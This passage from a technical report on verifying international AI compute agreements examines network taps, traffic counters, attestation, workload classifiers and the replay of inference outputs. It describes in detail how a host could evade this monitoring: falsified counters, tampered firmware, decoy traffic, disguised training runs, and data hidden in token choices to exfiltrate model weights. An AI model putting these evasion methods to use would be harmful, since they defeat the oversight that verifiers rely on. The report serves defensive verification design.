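**The host must not be able to predict which link will be drawn for monitoring next.** If it can, it can move the hidden traffic to another link, and load balancing makes such moves easy. A passive splitter helps because it diverts the same share of light whether or not the recorder is connected, so the host can't detect the choice from the live link. But the optical switch sits in the host's building, where its sound or power use might reveal a change, so it needs shielding.

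The choice must also depend on a number the host does not know. Cankaya and colleagues use coin-flip protocols to produce random numbers for rewriting packet headers, so that neither side can choose them. A coin flip usually reveals its result to both sides, so the host would learn the number. The verifier could instead generate a secret starting number, give the host a hash of it in advance, and reveal it later. The host could then confirm that the verifier had not picked particular links to spy on.

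The formula assumes that the hidden traffic is present during every draw. If it is present only a fraction *f* of the time, and the draws are short and randomly timed, *k*/256 becomes *f* × *k*/256.

A host could train the 671-billion-parameter model across pods, exchanging data every 500 steps over one 400 Gb/s scale-out link per pod. An uncompressed exchange would occupy the link for 27 seconds every 83 minutes. A sampler that changes links every second would have about a 10% chance of landing on the right link during one exchange. The chance of doing so at least once passes 95% after 29 exchanges, or about 40 hours.

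If the host compresses the data 150-fold, each exchange lasts 0.18 seconds. The sampler then has little more than a 1 in 256 chance of catching any given exchange, and would need about 766 exchanges, or 44 days, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 20 pods took part and each had its own sampler, this would fall to a little over two days. Training runs of this size normally last weeks or months, so even short bursts are risky for the host.

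These times are based on a recorder that captures everything on the link it monitors. In Cankaya's low-cost design, the recorder captures only about 20 Gb/s, roughly a fortieth of the link's two-way capacity, so it could miss a burst even while monitoring the right link. A faster recorder, or one that starts when traffic suddenly rises, would miss less.

The host could also spread the hidden data evenly over time. At 14 Mb/s, every sample from the link carrying it would include some of it, but it would make up less than 2 MB of the 50 GB that a full 400 Gb/s link carries each second.

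**The verifier must be able to tell when a captured sample is undeclared.** Cankaya proposes that the host label each transfer with details such as the job, the model layer and the training step, so that a replay can find the data and check it. The labels use almost no bandwidth, but the host writes them and can put false ones on hidden traffic. The broader task is to verify, from the data exchanged between a cluster's chips, that the cluster ran only the claimed work. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

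Imperfect recognition lowers the odds of detection here, as it does for cable inspections. If the verifier recognizes only 10% of the hidden samples it captures, 1,000 draws have about a 32% chance of exposing one hidden link, instead of 98%, and the verifier needs about 7,700 draws for a 95% chance.

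## Falsified counters and tampered monitoring equipment

Every network adapter and switch already counts the traffic that passes through it, so the cheapest way to monitor a data center is to read those counters. But the host runs these machines and can change the counts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software monitor trivially spoofable for this reason. The verifier's taps are harder to falsify, but they are electronic devices that would spend years inside the host's building, where the host could try to tamper with them.

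### The path of a byte count

A count goes through five steps between the cable and the verifier.

| Step | What happens | Who can change the count |
|---|---|---|
| Network chip | Circuits count packets and bytes at each port | The chip's manufacturer |
| Firmware | A small built-in program reads, stores and resets the counts | Anyone who can install firmware that the device accepts |
| Driver and operating system | Software copies the counts to where other programs can read them | The machine's administrator |
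| Monitoring program | It reads the counts at intervals and sends them on | The machine's administrator |
| Database and report | Software stores the readings and compares them with the limit | Whoever runs the database |

Once a traffic counter is falsified, later steps in the monitoring system pass on the false number with no sign of error. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes a telemetry service that collects data from standard operating-system interfaces, and a dashboard that takes all its information from that service. If the operating system reported half the real traffic, the dashboard would show the same false figure.

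A digital signature protects a count only after the monitoring program has signed it. Nobody can then alter the count in the database unnoticed, but if the operating system gives the program a false count, the program will sign that too.

The later steps are the easiest to alter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think an average developer could hide a violation from their monitor without much effort. Changing the firmware is harder, because the device normally accepts only programs signed by its manufacturer, but a state could get the manufacturer's help or find a flaw. Intelligence agencies are known to have altered network equipment, both on its way to customers and after installation. Once the firmware gives false counts, every program that relies on it will show the same false counts.

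Inspectors could send a known amount of test data through a port and check that the counter rises by that amount. This would reveal a faulty counter, but altered firmware could count the test data correctly and leave out only the hidden traffic. Inspectors could also compare the counters at both ends of a cable, one in the server and one in the switch. The host would then have to falsify both counters so that they match, which is more work but well within a state's ability.

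### Mirrored ports and splitters

Most data center switches support port mirroring, which copies packets from selected ports to a spare port where an engineer connects a recorder. It gives the verifier whole packets instead of traffic totals, and it works on copper cables as well as fiber.

A switch that mirrors traffic to a recorder makes the copy according to the host's settings and firmware. The host could exclude a port or a type of packet, and the recorder would receive a stream with no obvious gap. The host could also blame missing packets on ordinary technical limits. A 400 Gb/s link carries up to 800 Gb/s across both directions, but a 400 Gb/s mirror port can send only half that to the recorder, so the switch discards the excess. Inspectors can therefore use mirrored traffic to prove a violation, but not to rule one out.

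A passive splitter divides the light after it leaves the sending laser. Both branches carry the same signal, so the host's firmware cannot send a packet down the fiber without also sending it to the tap.

The host still controls the laser. If the tap receives only 10% of the light, the host might lower the power enough that the copy becomes unreadable while the live link still works. The tap can measure the light it receives and the errors in the signal, so the agreement could set limits for both.

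### Secure boot and remote attestation

If the verifier has to rely on the host's counters, it needs evidence that the machines run approved software. With **secure boot**, permanent code in a chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it.

**Remote attestation** adds a report to an outside verifier. The machine records a hash of each program as it starts. The verifier sends a random number, and a security chip signs this number and the hashes with a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report. The verifier compares the hashes with those of the approved programs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest this kind of attestation as a stronger alternative to trusting the host's own statements.

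The signature identifies the software that started but doesn't prove that its output is true. An approved monitoring program can still read a false count from a network adapter, because the adapter runs its own firmware. The adapters, switches and service processors would therefore need to attest to their software too. The attestation report describes the machine at startup, so an attacker who exploits a flaw later may be able to change the running program without changing the recorded hashes.

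The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, whose certificate authenticates the chip's key. Suppose the United States and China inspected each other's data centers, and both used network cards from an American company. Chinese inspectors in the United States would depend on certificates from a company that the US government could compel to certify altered chips. American inspectors in China would have more reason to trust the certificates, but the Chinese operators might fear that the cards contained a hidden function.

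Physical access weakens attestation further. The host can take a chip to a laboratory and measure its power use, disturb its voltage or open its package. If it extracts the private key, it can sign a valid report for a machine that runs something else. Separate keys for each chip would limit the damage. But in his working paper, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee tamper resistance against a highly capable state, so he relies on physical monitoring.

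Baker and colleagues think security features inside AI chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification method. But they list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems, and warn that operators may have to replace insecure chips. Researchers would need a way to scan a finished chip and check that it matches its published design. They would also need to develop well-vetted open designs for secure boot and tamper protection, and chipmakers would have to adopt them. Attestation is more useful today against a company acting alone than against a state that can call on its own chip industry.

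### Limiters that the verifier controls

A bandwidth limiter blocks traffic above the agreed rate instead of reporting it, so the verifier has less need to trust a count. This benefit is lost if the host can reprogram the limiter.

Amodo Design's 2026 limiter for server trays runs on data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and memory. The limit is separate from the server's main operating system, so the server's administrator can't remove it by changing an operating system setting.

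Anyone who can install software on the DPU can still lift the limit. Operators normally manage these cards centrally, and NVIDIA describes a framework for installing and configuring the cards' software at scale. Under a treaty, the verifier would have to control installation and configuration, as well as the keys that authorize updates. It would also have to keep the host from replacing the cards or connecting the server through another port.

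Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes placing the limiter at the boundary of each pod instead. In one example, a pod is a single rack of 72 GPUs, so a data center with 200,000 GPUs would need about 2,800 limiters, compared with 25,000 if each eight-GPU server had its own. Fewer limiters would be easier to seal and guard, but traffic between servers in the same rack would have no limit.

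Lucid Computing's limiter would restrict the average traffic over an interval such as one minute. With a limit of 1 Mb/s, the host could send 7.5 MB in a single burst and then nothing for the rest of the minute. Such bursts would not help with training, which depends on the total amount of data that gets through.

The verifier can check the limiter by putting a splitter on its output and using a separate receiver to measure whether the traffic stays under the limit. Recording all the traffic is also easy at such a low rate. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that the hashing hardware of an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU reached about 162 Gb/s in tests, which is too slow for a 400 Gb/s link but more than 100,000 times the rate that a 1 Mb/s limit allows.

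A declared training run across pods needs more bandwidth than any useful limit would allow, so the verifier has to measure the traffic on those links.

### Checking counters against taps

Data that enters a switch must leave it or get lost. Unless the switch duplicates packets or adds gradients together,

bytes in = bytes out + bytes dropped.

If the host controls all three numbers, this check is almost worthless, because the host can subtract the hidden traffic from both sides and the totals still balance. The verifier has to measure at least one of the numbers itself.

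The verifier could check the host's counters, which would cover all 256 links continuously, by tapping scale-out links at random as described earlier. The host would send hashes of its counter readings for every link before learning which link the verifier had measured, so it could not then correct the reading for that link.

On the tapped cable, the port's count and the tap's count should agree almost exactly, because no switch can drop a packet between the sending port and the splitter. If the clocks of the port and the tap differ by a millisecond, the counts on a full 400 Gb/s link differ by about 50 MB, which is less than a millionth of what the link can carry in an hour. The verifier can therefore detect quite small changes to the counters.

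An untampered counter includes the hidden traffic in its total, so the host has to explain why the link carried more data than the declared job needed. It can claim that the excess came from packets the network lost and resent.

Suppose the declared job should have delivered 100 terabytes (TB) over one link in an hour, a little over half of what a 400 Gb/s link can carry in one direction. Some packets get lost after crossing the tap and have to be resent, so the tap counts them again. If the parties allow 0.1% for these repeats, the tap should record between 100 and 100.1 TB, not counting packet headers. The 0.1% is illustrative, and the real figure depends on the network. The table shows what different kinds of hidden traffic would add if there were no genuine repeats.

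| Hidden traffic | Added in an hour | Total at the tap | Outside the 0.1% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed exchange every 500 steps (2.1 Gb/s) | 966 GB | 100.97 TB | Yes |
| The same, compressed 150 times (14 Mb/s) | 6.4 GB | 100.006 TB | No |
| Largest channel that fits in the margin (222 Mb/s) | 100 GB | 100.1 TB | No |

The margin is large enough to hide a channel more than 15 times as fast as the compressed training exchange. The verifier would need a margin below about 0.006% to detect that exchange from totals alone.

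The check also has to treat each link separately. If each of the 256 links carried 100 TB an hour, a 0.1% margin on their combined traffic would be 25.6 TB an hour, or 57 Gb/s. That is enough for more than 25 of the uncompressed exchanges.

Hashes can reduce the margin. A repeated packet has the same contents as the original, so its hash should match an earlier one, while new data disguised as a repeat would have no match. The verifier can subtract the real repeats and ask the host to explain the rest. This works only if the taps hash packets individually and record both copies. Load balancing can send the repeat over a different link, and a recorder that samples one link at a time will usually miss one of the copies. Hashing every packet on a link gives the verifier a much tighter check than random sampling does.

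Packets lost before they reach the tap have the opposite effect, because the server counts them as sent but the tap never records them. If 20 GB of declared data is lost on the way to the tap and the host adds 20 GB of hidden data, the tap's total still matches the server's declared total. The verifier should therefore compare the tap's total with the nearest port's as well as with the servers'.

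### Missing and late records

The host may also try to tamper with the taps. In his research note, Cankaya lists forged, dropped, delayed and modified records among the main threats, along with malicious firmware and altered supply chains.

A missing record is the easiest of these to notice. If the tap numbers its records and sends one at fixed intervals even when the link is idle, any gap shows that something went wrong. Cankaya's working paper similarly argues that the host would gain little by shutting down the verifier's equipment, because the verifier would notice the missing hashes. The host would instead have to make the equipment produce plausible false records.

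The host could also try to overload the tap by sending traffic in small packets. Amodo Design connected a 32-core server to a 400 Gb/s link and measured how fast it could hash incoming packets. The faster algorithms kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but none of the algorithms kept up at 512 bytes or less, and the server lost some of the traffic. At the minimum packet size, a full 400 Gb/s link carries about 595 million packets per second, roughly 100 times as many as with the 9,000-byte packets common in AI data centers.

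Counting packets takes much less work than hashing them, so the tap could report how many it counted and how many it hashed. If it counted more than it hashed, the verifier would know that some traffic had gone unrecorded. The agreement could also set a minimum average packet size for links that normally carry large transfers. Amodo Design plans to test programmable chips, which it expects to be more compact than a server on every link.

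A delayed record could give the host time to prepare a cover story, or make traffic from one job appear to belong to another. Cankaya and colleagues propose that both sides record when each hash arrives. The two clocks should show nearly the same time, so neither side can later change the recorded time to suit itself.

### Forged records

A tap needs a hash function that prevents the host from altering data while keeping the same hash. Amodo Design illustrates the problem with CRC32, a common checksum for finding accidental errors. In its example, an attacker changes a payment from 1,000 to 9,000 and adjusts a few characters of padding to keep the checksum the same. A cryptographic hash makes this kind of substitution infeasible.

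The fingerprint also has to be long enough. If a hash function has *N* possible outputs, the average number of hashes before two match by accident is about

√(π*N*/2).

With 64-bit fingerprints, two packets would first share a fingerprint by chance after an average of about 5.4 billion packets, which a link full of the smallest packets would carry in nine seconds. With 128-bit fingerprints, it would take more than 1,200 years, so Amodo Design treats 128 bits as the minimum. A host that deliberately searches for a match can make far more attempts than there are packets, so a hash without a secret key should be even longer. The SHA-3 version in Cankaya's design produces 256 bits.

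Amodo Design's fastest algorithms, SipHash and AES-GMAC, require a secret key to produce a valid fingerprint. If the key stays inside the verifier's tap, the host can't forge records.

But the secret key conflicts with the host's right to check what the tap sends. Without the key, the host cannot recompute the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic. It would see only random-looking numbers, and a malicious tap could send stolen data that looked the same. The verifier could release the key later, but these algorithms are designed to protect records only while the key is secret. A host that had the key might be able to construct different data with the same fingerprint before the verifier challenged it.

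Cankaya's design combines an ordinary hash with a digital signature. The host can recompute the hash, but only the tap has the private key to sign it. The signature method should allow just one valid signature for each record, because a malicious tap could otherwise choose between several and hide a message in its choices.

This arrangement is somewhat slower. BLAKE3, the algorithm in Amodo Design's tests that remains secure without a secret key, reached the full 400 Gb/s only with 9,000-byte packets. The dedicated hashing circuits in Cankaya's estimate would avoid this limit.

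### Signing keys, cabinets and supply chains

If the host steals a tap's signing key, it can produce false records with valid signatures. To deceive the verifier, it would also have to block the real records and send the false ones over the line to the verifier. The verifier could still trust records it received before the theft, but not any that arrived afterward.

The tap can generate its own key and erase it if someone opens the case. Regular replacement would limit how long a stolen key remains useful. Like attestation, these measures are vulnerable because the host has physical access to the building, but the verifier has far fewer devices to protect. Cankaya's cost estimate for the edge of a 200,000-GPU data center includes about 150 programmable chips, which would fit in a few cabinets. Cameras and guards can watch those cabinets much more closely than they could watch 25,000 servers.

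A sealed cabinet protects the verifier but worries the host, which has to accept a rival state's cabinet next to its own machines without being able to look inside. The host could let the cabinet communicate only through agreed fibers and place its own shielding and radio sensors around it. The host also supplies the electricity, but a backup battery would keep the tap recording for a while if the host cut the power.

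Someone could also alter a tap before it reaches the data center. Cankaya suggests keeping the devices under surveillance throughout transport. This would also protect the host, because the verifier might otherwise add a disguised tap to the shipment.

The German company Infodas makes a network card for classified systems around a programmable chip, which it customizes in a secure facility after the chip is manufactured. According to Cankaya, this helps defend against hidden circuits because the chip's manufacturer does not know its final function. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO secrets. This approach can give a state confidence in its own equipment, but a rival state would have no reason to trust the facility.

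Inspecting the finished chip would not rule out tampering. Cankaya and colleagues' working paper describes a hardware attack that changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout, so it would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. The paper cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concludes that no single check on chip design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

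Cankaya's working paper proposes **duplicate processors**, several simple devices from separate supply chains that would all hash the same traffic. If one produces a different hash, either it has a fault or someone has altered it. To forge a record unnoticed, the host would have to compromise all of them in the same way. The devices also need different designs, so that they don't all share the same flaw.

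### The Trilateral Initiative

Nuclear arms control also needed equipment that both host and inspector could trust. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative. Its purpose was to let the IAEA confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of military use, even while the plutonium's shape was still secret.

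Radiation detectors could identify the plutonium, but their full measurements would also have revealed secrets about the weapons' design. The parties therefore developed an "information barrier", which kept the measurements inside the system and showed only whether the object passed a few agreed tests. These checked whether plutonium was present, whether its composition was typical of weapons, and whether its mass was above a threshold.

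The host had to be sure the equipment would not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure it would not pass a fake object. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication. The two conflict because a host does not want inspectors to handle a device after it has measured a secret object, and inspectors do not want to rely on a device that only the host can examine.

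The parties developed and demonstrated prototypes, but the IAEA never used the system for inspections. In his working paper, Cankaya argues that three decades of nuclear verification research have produced no electronics that both sides trust, except extremely simple chips. This is one reason he advises against trying to build a jointly trusted processor for AI treaties.

The information barrier is still a useful model for the closed facility where the parties would examine challenged data, since that facility would also report little more than a verdict. A network tap is easier to check than a radiation detector, because two correct processors that hash the same data always produce the same result. The host can therefore use its own equipment to check the verifier's tap without opening the tap. One radiation detector cannot check another's raw data bit for bit, because two measurements of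 the same object differ slightly.

The tap also has to meet more demanding requirements than an information barrier, which inspectors could have used on one container at a time, under supervision. The tap has to run for years without supervision and process up to 50 GB per second on a single link.

### How each side can check the other's equipment

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway for the edge in which no processor needs the trust of both sides. The splitters described earlier let the host compare the data before and after the verifier's equipment and see every bit that goes to the verifier. The line that carries the hashes works as follows:

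1. The verifier's processor hashes the traffic and sends the result along a fiber.
2. A splitter gives the host a copy. The host recomputes the hash from its own stored traffic and checks that the two match.
3. The original signal enters a converter that the host controls, which sends the hash on at a fixed time. Like the converters at a pod's boundary, it removes anything hidden in the light or the timing.
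4. Another splitter returns a copy of the output to the verifier's processor, which checks that the host's device has not changed the hash.

The host's device comes last, so it could still block or delay a record. But the verifier would notice the gap, and the returned copy would show where the record disappeared.

The verifier's processor might also encode a hidden message in its choice of hashes to send or in their order. In his working paper, Cankaya would require the processor to send the hashes in the order of the original traffic, in batches at fixed intervals. Deliberate faults could leak information too, one bit per fault. He suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

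The gateway also relies on the coin flips mentioned earlier, which produce random numbers for packet headers. Each side supplies a number generator, which commits to a list of numbers. Both generators then reveal their lists, and the gateway combines them. As long as one side's numbers are random, the result is random. The devices prepare the numbers in advance and use them in a fixed order, so this adds no delay to individual packets. Both sides can use splitters to check that the gateway used the right numbers.

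Both sides still have to trust the splitters and the optical parts that keep light from traveling backwards. If inspecting a part would destroy it, Cankaya's working paper suggests making that part easy to replace, so that either side can demand it for laboratory tests at any time.

Splitters on the output do little to protect the verifier if the host has compromised the processor. The processor could leave out the hashes of hidden traffic, and the host would have no reason to report the omission, even though it could see it in its own copy. Because the splitters mainly protect the host's secrets, the verifier also needs duplicate processors and sealed cabinets.

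No one has yet tested these protections together against a skilled attacker. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software at about 39 Mb/s, far below the 100 Gb/s typical of a link at a data center's edge. They point to commercial systems that already process packets at such speeds, and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to try to break it.

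## Decoy traffic and data hidden in permitted traffic

Even a tap that nobody has tampered with records only what the host chooses to send. The host can send decoy traffic to make a forbidden workload look like a permitted one. For example, it might send ordinary requests and answers over the same links as a secret training run. It can also use steganography, which here means hiding data inside permitted traffic, much as a writer can spell out a message in the second letter of every word.

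Decoys work against a verifier who judges traffic by its overall appearance. Hidden data can get past even a verifier who reads every message, as long as there is no correct value to check some of the bits against.

### Decoys against three kinds of monitoring

| Monitoring | What the verifier checks | Effect of a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern classifier | Whether volume and timing look like training or inference | May change the verdict |
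| Bandwidth cap | Whether total traffic stays under the limit | Uses up part of the allowance |
| Content check | Whether sampled data matches a declared computation | Fails unless the decoy is the true output of that computation |

A pattern classifier is the easiest of these to mislead. The host cannot remove the traffic that a forbidden job needs, but it can slow that traffic down, spread it out and add other traffic around it.

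Decoys do not help against a fixed cap. If the limit is 1 Mb/s and the host sends 0.4 Mb/s of decoys, only 0.6 Mb/s remains for the forbidden job. The cap's weakness is its exceptions, because the host may be able to disguise forbidden traffic as exempt traffic.

To pass a content check, a decoy must be the output that the declared model gives for the declared request. The host can produce such outputs, but doing so takes computing time away from the secret job.

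### Tests of workload classification

In their network test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin used simple alert levels, not a trained classifier, and the host sent no decoys. The adversarial tests of classifiers used measurements taken on the chips themselves.

The largest is in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They read nine of the counters built into Nvidia GPUs once per second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic between the GPU and the rest of its server. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in all. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the program was designed to look like something other than training.

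The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the work that was not training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 6,000 GPUs at any moment in a data center with 200,000 GPUs doing only permitted work. The verifier could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more training.

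Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds of designing new disguises and retraining the classifier on them. To simulate a host with a new kind of disguise, they trained the classifier on all but one of 20 families of disguise and tested it on the one they had left out. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% when the average also included those designed with access.

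That access made a large difference. In the last round, the simulated host could examine the current classifier and time its training to avoid detection, and it escaped up to 94% of the time. The classifier caught 43–87% of new attacks after training on others of this kind, and all of them after training on the same attack. A verifier should therefore keep its classifier secret, and it should store its measurements so that it can recheck them whenever it learns of a new disguise.

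The classifier did best on disguised training that used several GPUs at once, the kind a treaty would most need it to detect. It detected at least 99.6% of this training, although the tests used at most eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari think traffic between the GPUs gives the classifier more evidence and the host more to disguise.

All these results assume that the host has not falsified the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier used only the current to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

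The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the program changes the model's weights. The GPU draws less power then because it is mostly moving data in memory. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to hide this and made 680 more recordings. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Detection by a classifier trained only on honest work | After training on the other three disguises |
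|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing in decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing decoy inference with LoRA training | 30–74% | 48–88% |

LoRA was the hardest to detect because it changes only a small set of weights, which makes the update short. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power raised detection to 98–100%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed this rule after they knew the disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would handle a new disguise.

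The disguises slowed training by 28–69% compared with openly fine-tuning the whole model. At the upper end, a run takes more than three times as long. A state might accept this, but the delay also gives the verifier more time to notice the run.

A disguise that works once will probably work again on the same model and chip, and the host can rehearse in private. Repeated recordings over a run of weeks are therefore probably not independent tests. If they were, even a detection rate of 48% in five seconds would expose the host within a minute. The verifier also has to distinguish real detections from a steady flow of false alarms.

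### Comparing a workload with its own declaration

The verifier can make the host's task harder by checking whether the measurements look like the specific work the host declared, rather than whether they look like training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only from examples of the declared work, which was inference and idling, with no examples of training or any disguise.

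The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, under all five disguises tested. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the host's own chips. If the host secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to accept training. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. Detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero, and the detector raised no alarms. Testing the detector on open training would not have revealed the problem either, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of that.

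The verifier therefore has to control what runs during the recording. Kimpson used a small model of 168 million parameters and did not test a host that adjusts its disguise to the detector. A real inference service also varies more than his did because users come and go, so its reference would have to cover a wider range of behavior and might leave more room for decoys.

No one has published a similar test on network traffic. The principle should carry over, because a decoy that has to match the declared job's traffic is harder to make than one that only has to look like inference. But the host writes the declaration and can choose a job whose traffic resembles the secret job's, so a verifier has to inspect the traffic's contents to rule this out.

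### Exceptions for loading a model

In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's measurements, training and inference both began with the same burst of traffic, as the servers loaded the model. A monitor that measures only traffic volume cannot determine which job will follow, or whether the data is a model.

The exception for loading models can allow much more data than the cap does. If a pod may load the 671-billion-parameter model once every 48 hours, the exception allows 1.342 TB per load. That averages 62 Mb/s, or 62 times a cap of 1 Mb/s. The long gaps between loads make the exception a poor way to exchange gradients, but the host could use it to load a forbidden model or a large set of training data.

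A content check works especially well here because an approved model is a fixed file. The tap can hash the data as it enters the pod, and the verifier can compare the hashes with those of the approved file. Every bit should match, so nobody has to rerun a computation. The parties only have to agree in advance how to divide the file among the servers. Training data is also fixed once the host declares it. Checkpoints are harder to check because the host creates them during the run, so the verifier has to replay part of the training.

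The parties can also make exceptions less frequent. At the hardware failure rate used earlier, a pod of 256 GPUs has an unexpected failure about once every eight days. An operator that reloads models only after failures would need openings far less often than every two days. An operator that often switches models would need more openings, but could reduce the number by keeping approved models on drives inside the pod.

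### The content check, step by step

For an answer that leaves the data center, the check works as follows:

1. **Capture.** A tap copies the packets as they pass through the edge.
2. **Commitment.** The tap hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier. The host stores the contents, along with the request that led to them and a list of which answers each hash covers.
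3. **Random challenge.** Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The host cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep all its records in order.
4. **Disclosure.** The host sends the matching requests, answers and settings to the protected facility, where computers check them against the hash.
5. **Replay.** The facility runs the declared model on the request and checks that it gives the same answer.
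6. **Verdict.** The facility reports whether the records matched. Separate software can then judge whether the work itself broke the agreement.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example of the list in step 2. Suppose each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The next hash starts with the remaining 40. The host has to disclose both requests to answer a challenge to the first hash.

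The number of packets covered by each hash is a compromise between storage and the amount of work the facility must replay when challenged. With one hash per packet, the facility would replay very little for each challenge, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. One hash per month would need almost no storage, but a single challenge would mean replaying a month of work. With 100 packets per hash, the verifier would store about 2 petabytes a year.

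Larger groups also protect the host's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one fast hashing chip could guess a meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens within a month by trying likely combinations. They suggest at least ten tokens per message, or a hash that covers many messages.

The host has to store much more than the verifier. For the same cluster, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cluster's cost. They consider the estimate pessimistic because it includes the bulky streaming wrapper around every token.

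The same method is hard to apply to traffic between pods, because nobody could store all of it. Cankaya suggests two alternatives. The tap could store the few samples it captures, or the host could record enough about its software to recreate the exact data when challenged. He considers the second more speculative, because any error in the recreated data would change its hash.

A successful replay shows that an answer belongs to a declared request, but not which chips produced it or what else those chips did. The verifier must therefore also compare total output with capacity. The host could try to inflate its output by sending stored answers to repeated requests, so the verifier should count repeats separately from new work.

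### Why AI outputs do not replay exactly

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program picks one using random numbers. If the host could choose those numbers afterward, it could justify almost any plausible answer. The parties can prevent this by fixing the seed, the starting value used to generate the random numbers. The replay then uses the same seed and should make the same choices.

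Small differences remain because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on its software, its hardware and how many requests it processes together. This usually changes the token probabilities only slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the program picks.

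A verifier that rejects small mismatches risks accusing an honest host. If it accepts them, the host can create some on purpose to encode a message. Random challenges do not expose this because every altered answer stays within the tolerance.

*DiFR: Inference Verification Despite Nondeterminism* (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares each output token with what a trusted copy of the model would produce from the same seed. About 300 tokens are enough to reliably detect whether a provider has substituted a version of the model with its weights rounded to four bits. This limits a host's ability to declare one model and run another, but a host that runs the declared model and alters an occasional token is harder to detect.

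Rinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much data such a host could still hide. Their strongest result is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens means that each freely chosen token could carry about 17 bits. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the checks reduced this to less than 0.5% of that, or roughly 0.1 bits per token, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

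This is a reduction of about 200 times, but large clusters produce a great many tokens. Cankaya and colleagues assume 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At 40 Mbit/s, the host could copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That rate is a worst case, which assumes that every GPU is busy and the host controls every answer. The earlier yardstick of 160–320 kbit/s is for a cluster that produces a quarter as many tokens. The same leak from that cluster would be 10 Mbit/s, which is still 30 to 60 times the yardstick.

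Later researchers have tried to remove the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that inference can repeat bit for bit if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same, so the host would have to log these details for each answer. With its V4 model in April 2026, DeepSeek published software whose results do not depend on how many requests the GPU processes together. Cankaya and colleagues take this as evidence that exact replay can work in a large commercial system, although the claim that it reduces speed only slightly is DeepSeek's own.

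The facility would then need either the same type of GPU as the host or software that imitates that GPU's rounding. If it used the GPU, it could place taps around the machine so that the verifier would not have to trust the machine. Researchers have built accurate software models of the arithmetic units in Nvidia's chips, but someone still has to extend them to whole inference systems.

Cankaya and colleagues also suggest letting the gateway at the edge choose each token. The cluster would send it about 50 candidates with their probabilities, and the gateway would add just enough noise to mask the rounding differences before picking one. They estimate that this would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. Nobody has tested how it would affect the quality of the answers.

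### How much data permitted traffic can hide

A free bit is one that the verifier cannot predict or check, such as part of a random number in a packet header. Cankaya gives a simple rule for how much data these bits can carry:

capacity = free bits per event × events per second.

An event can be a request, a packet or a status report. Suppose a cluster handles 10,000 requests per second, and each answer contains one byte that the host can set as it likes. The capacity is

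8 × 10,000 = 80,000 bits per second, or 80 kbit/s.

This is half the stricter figure in the yardstick, so two free bytes per request would reach it. Some ordinary fields are larger. Each new internet connection starts with a 32-bit sequence number, which is normally random. If every request opens a new connection, this field alone can carry 320 kbit/s.

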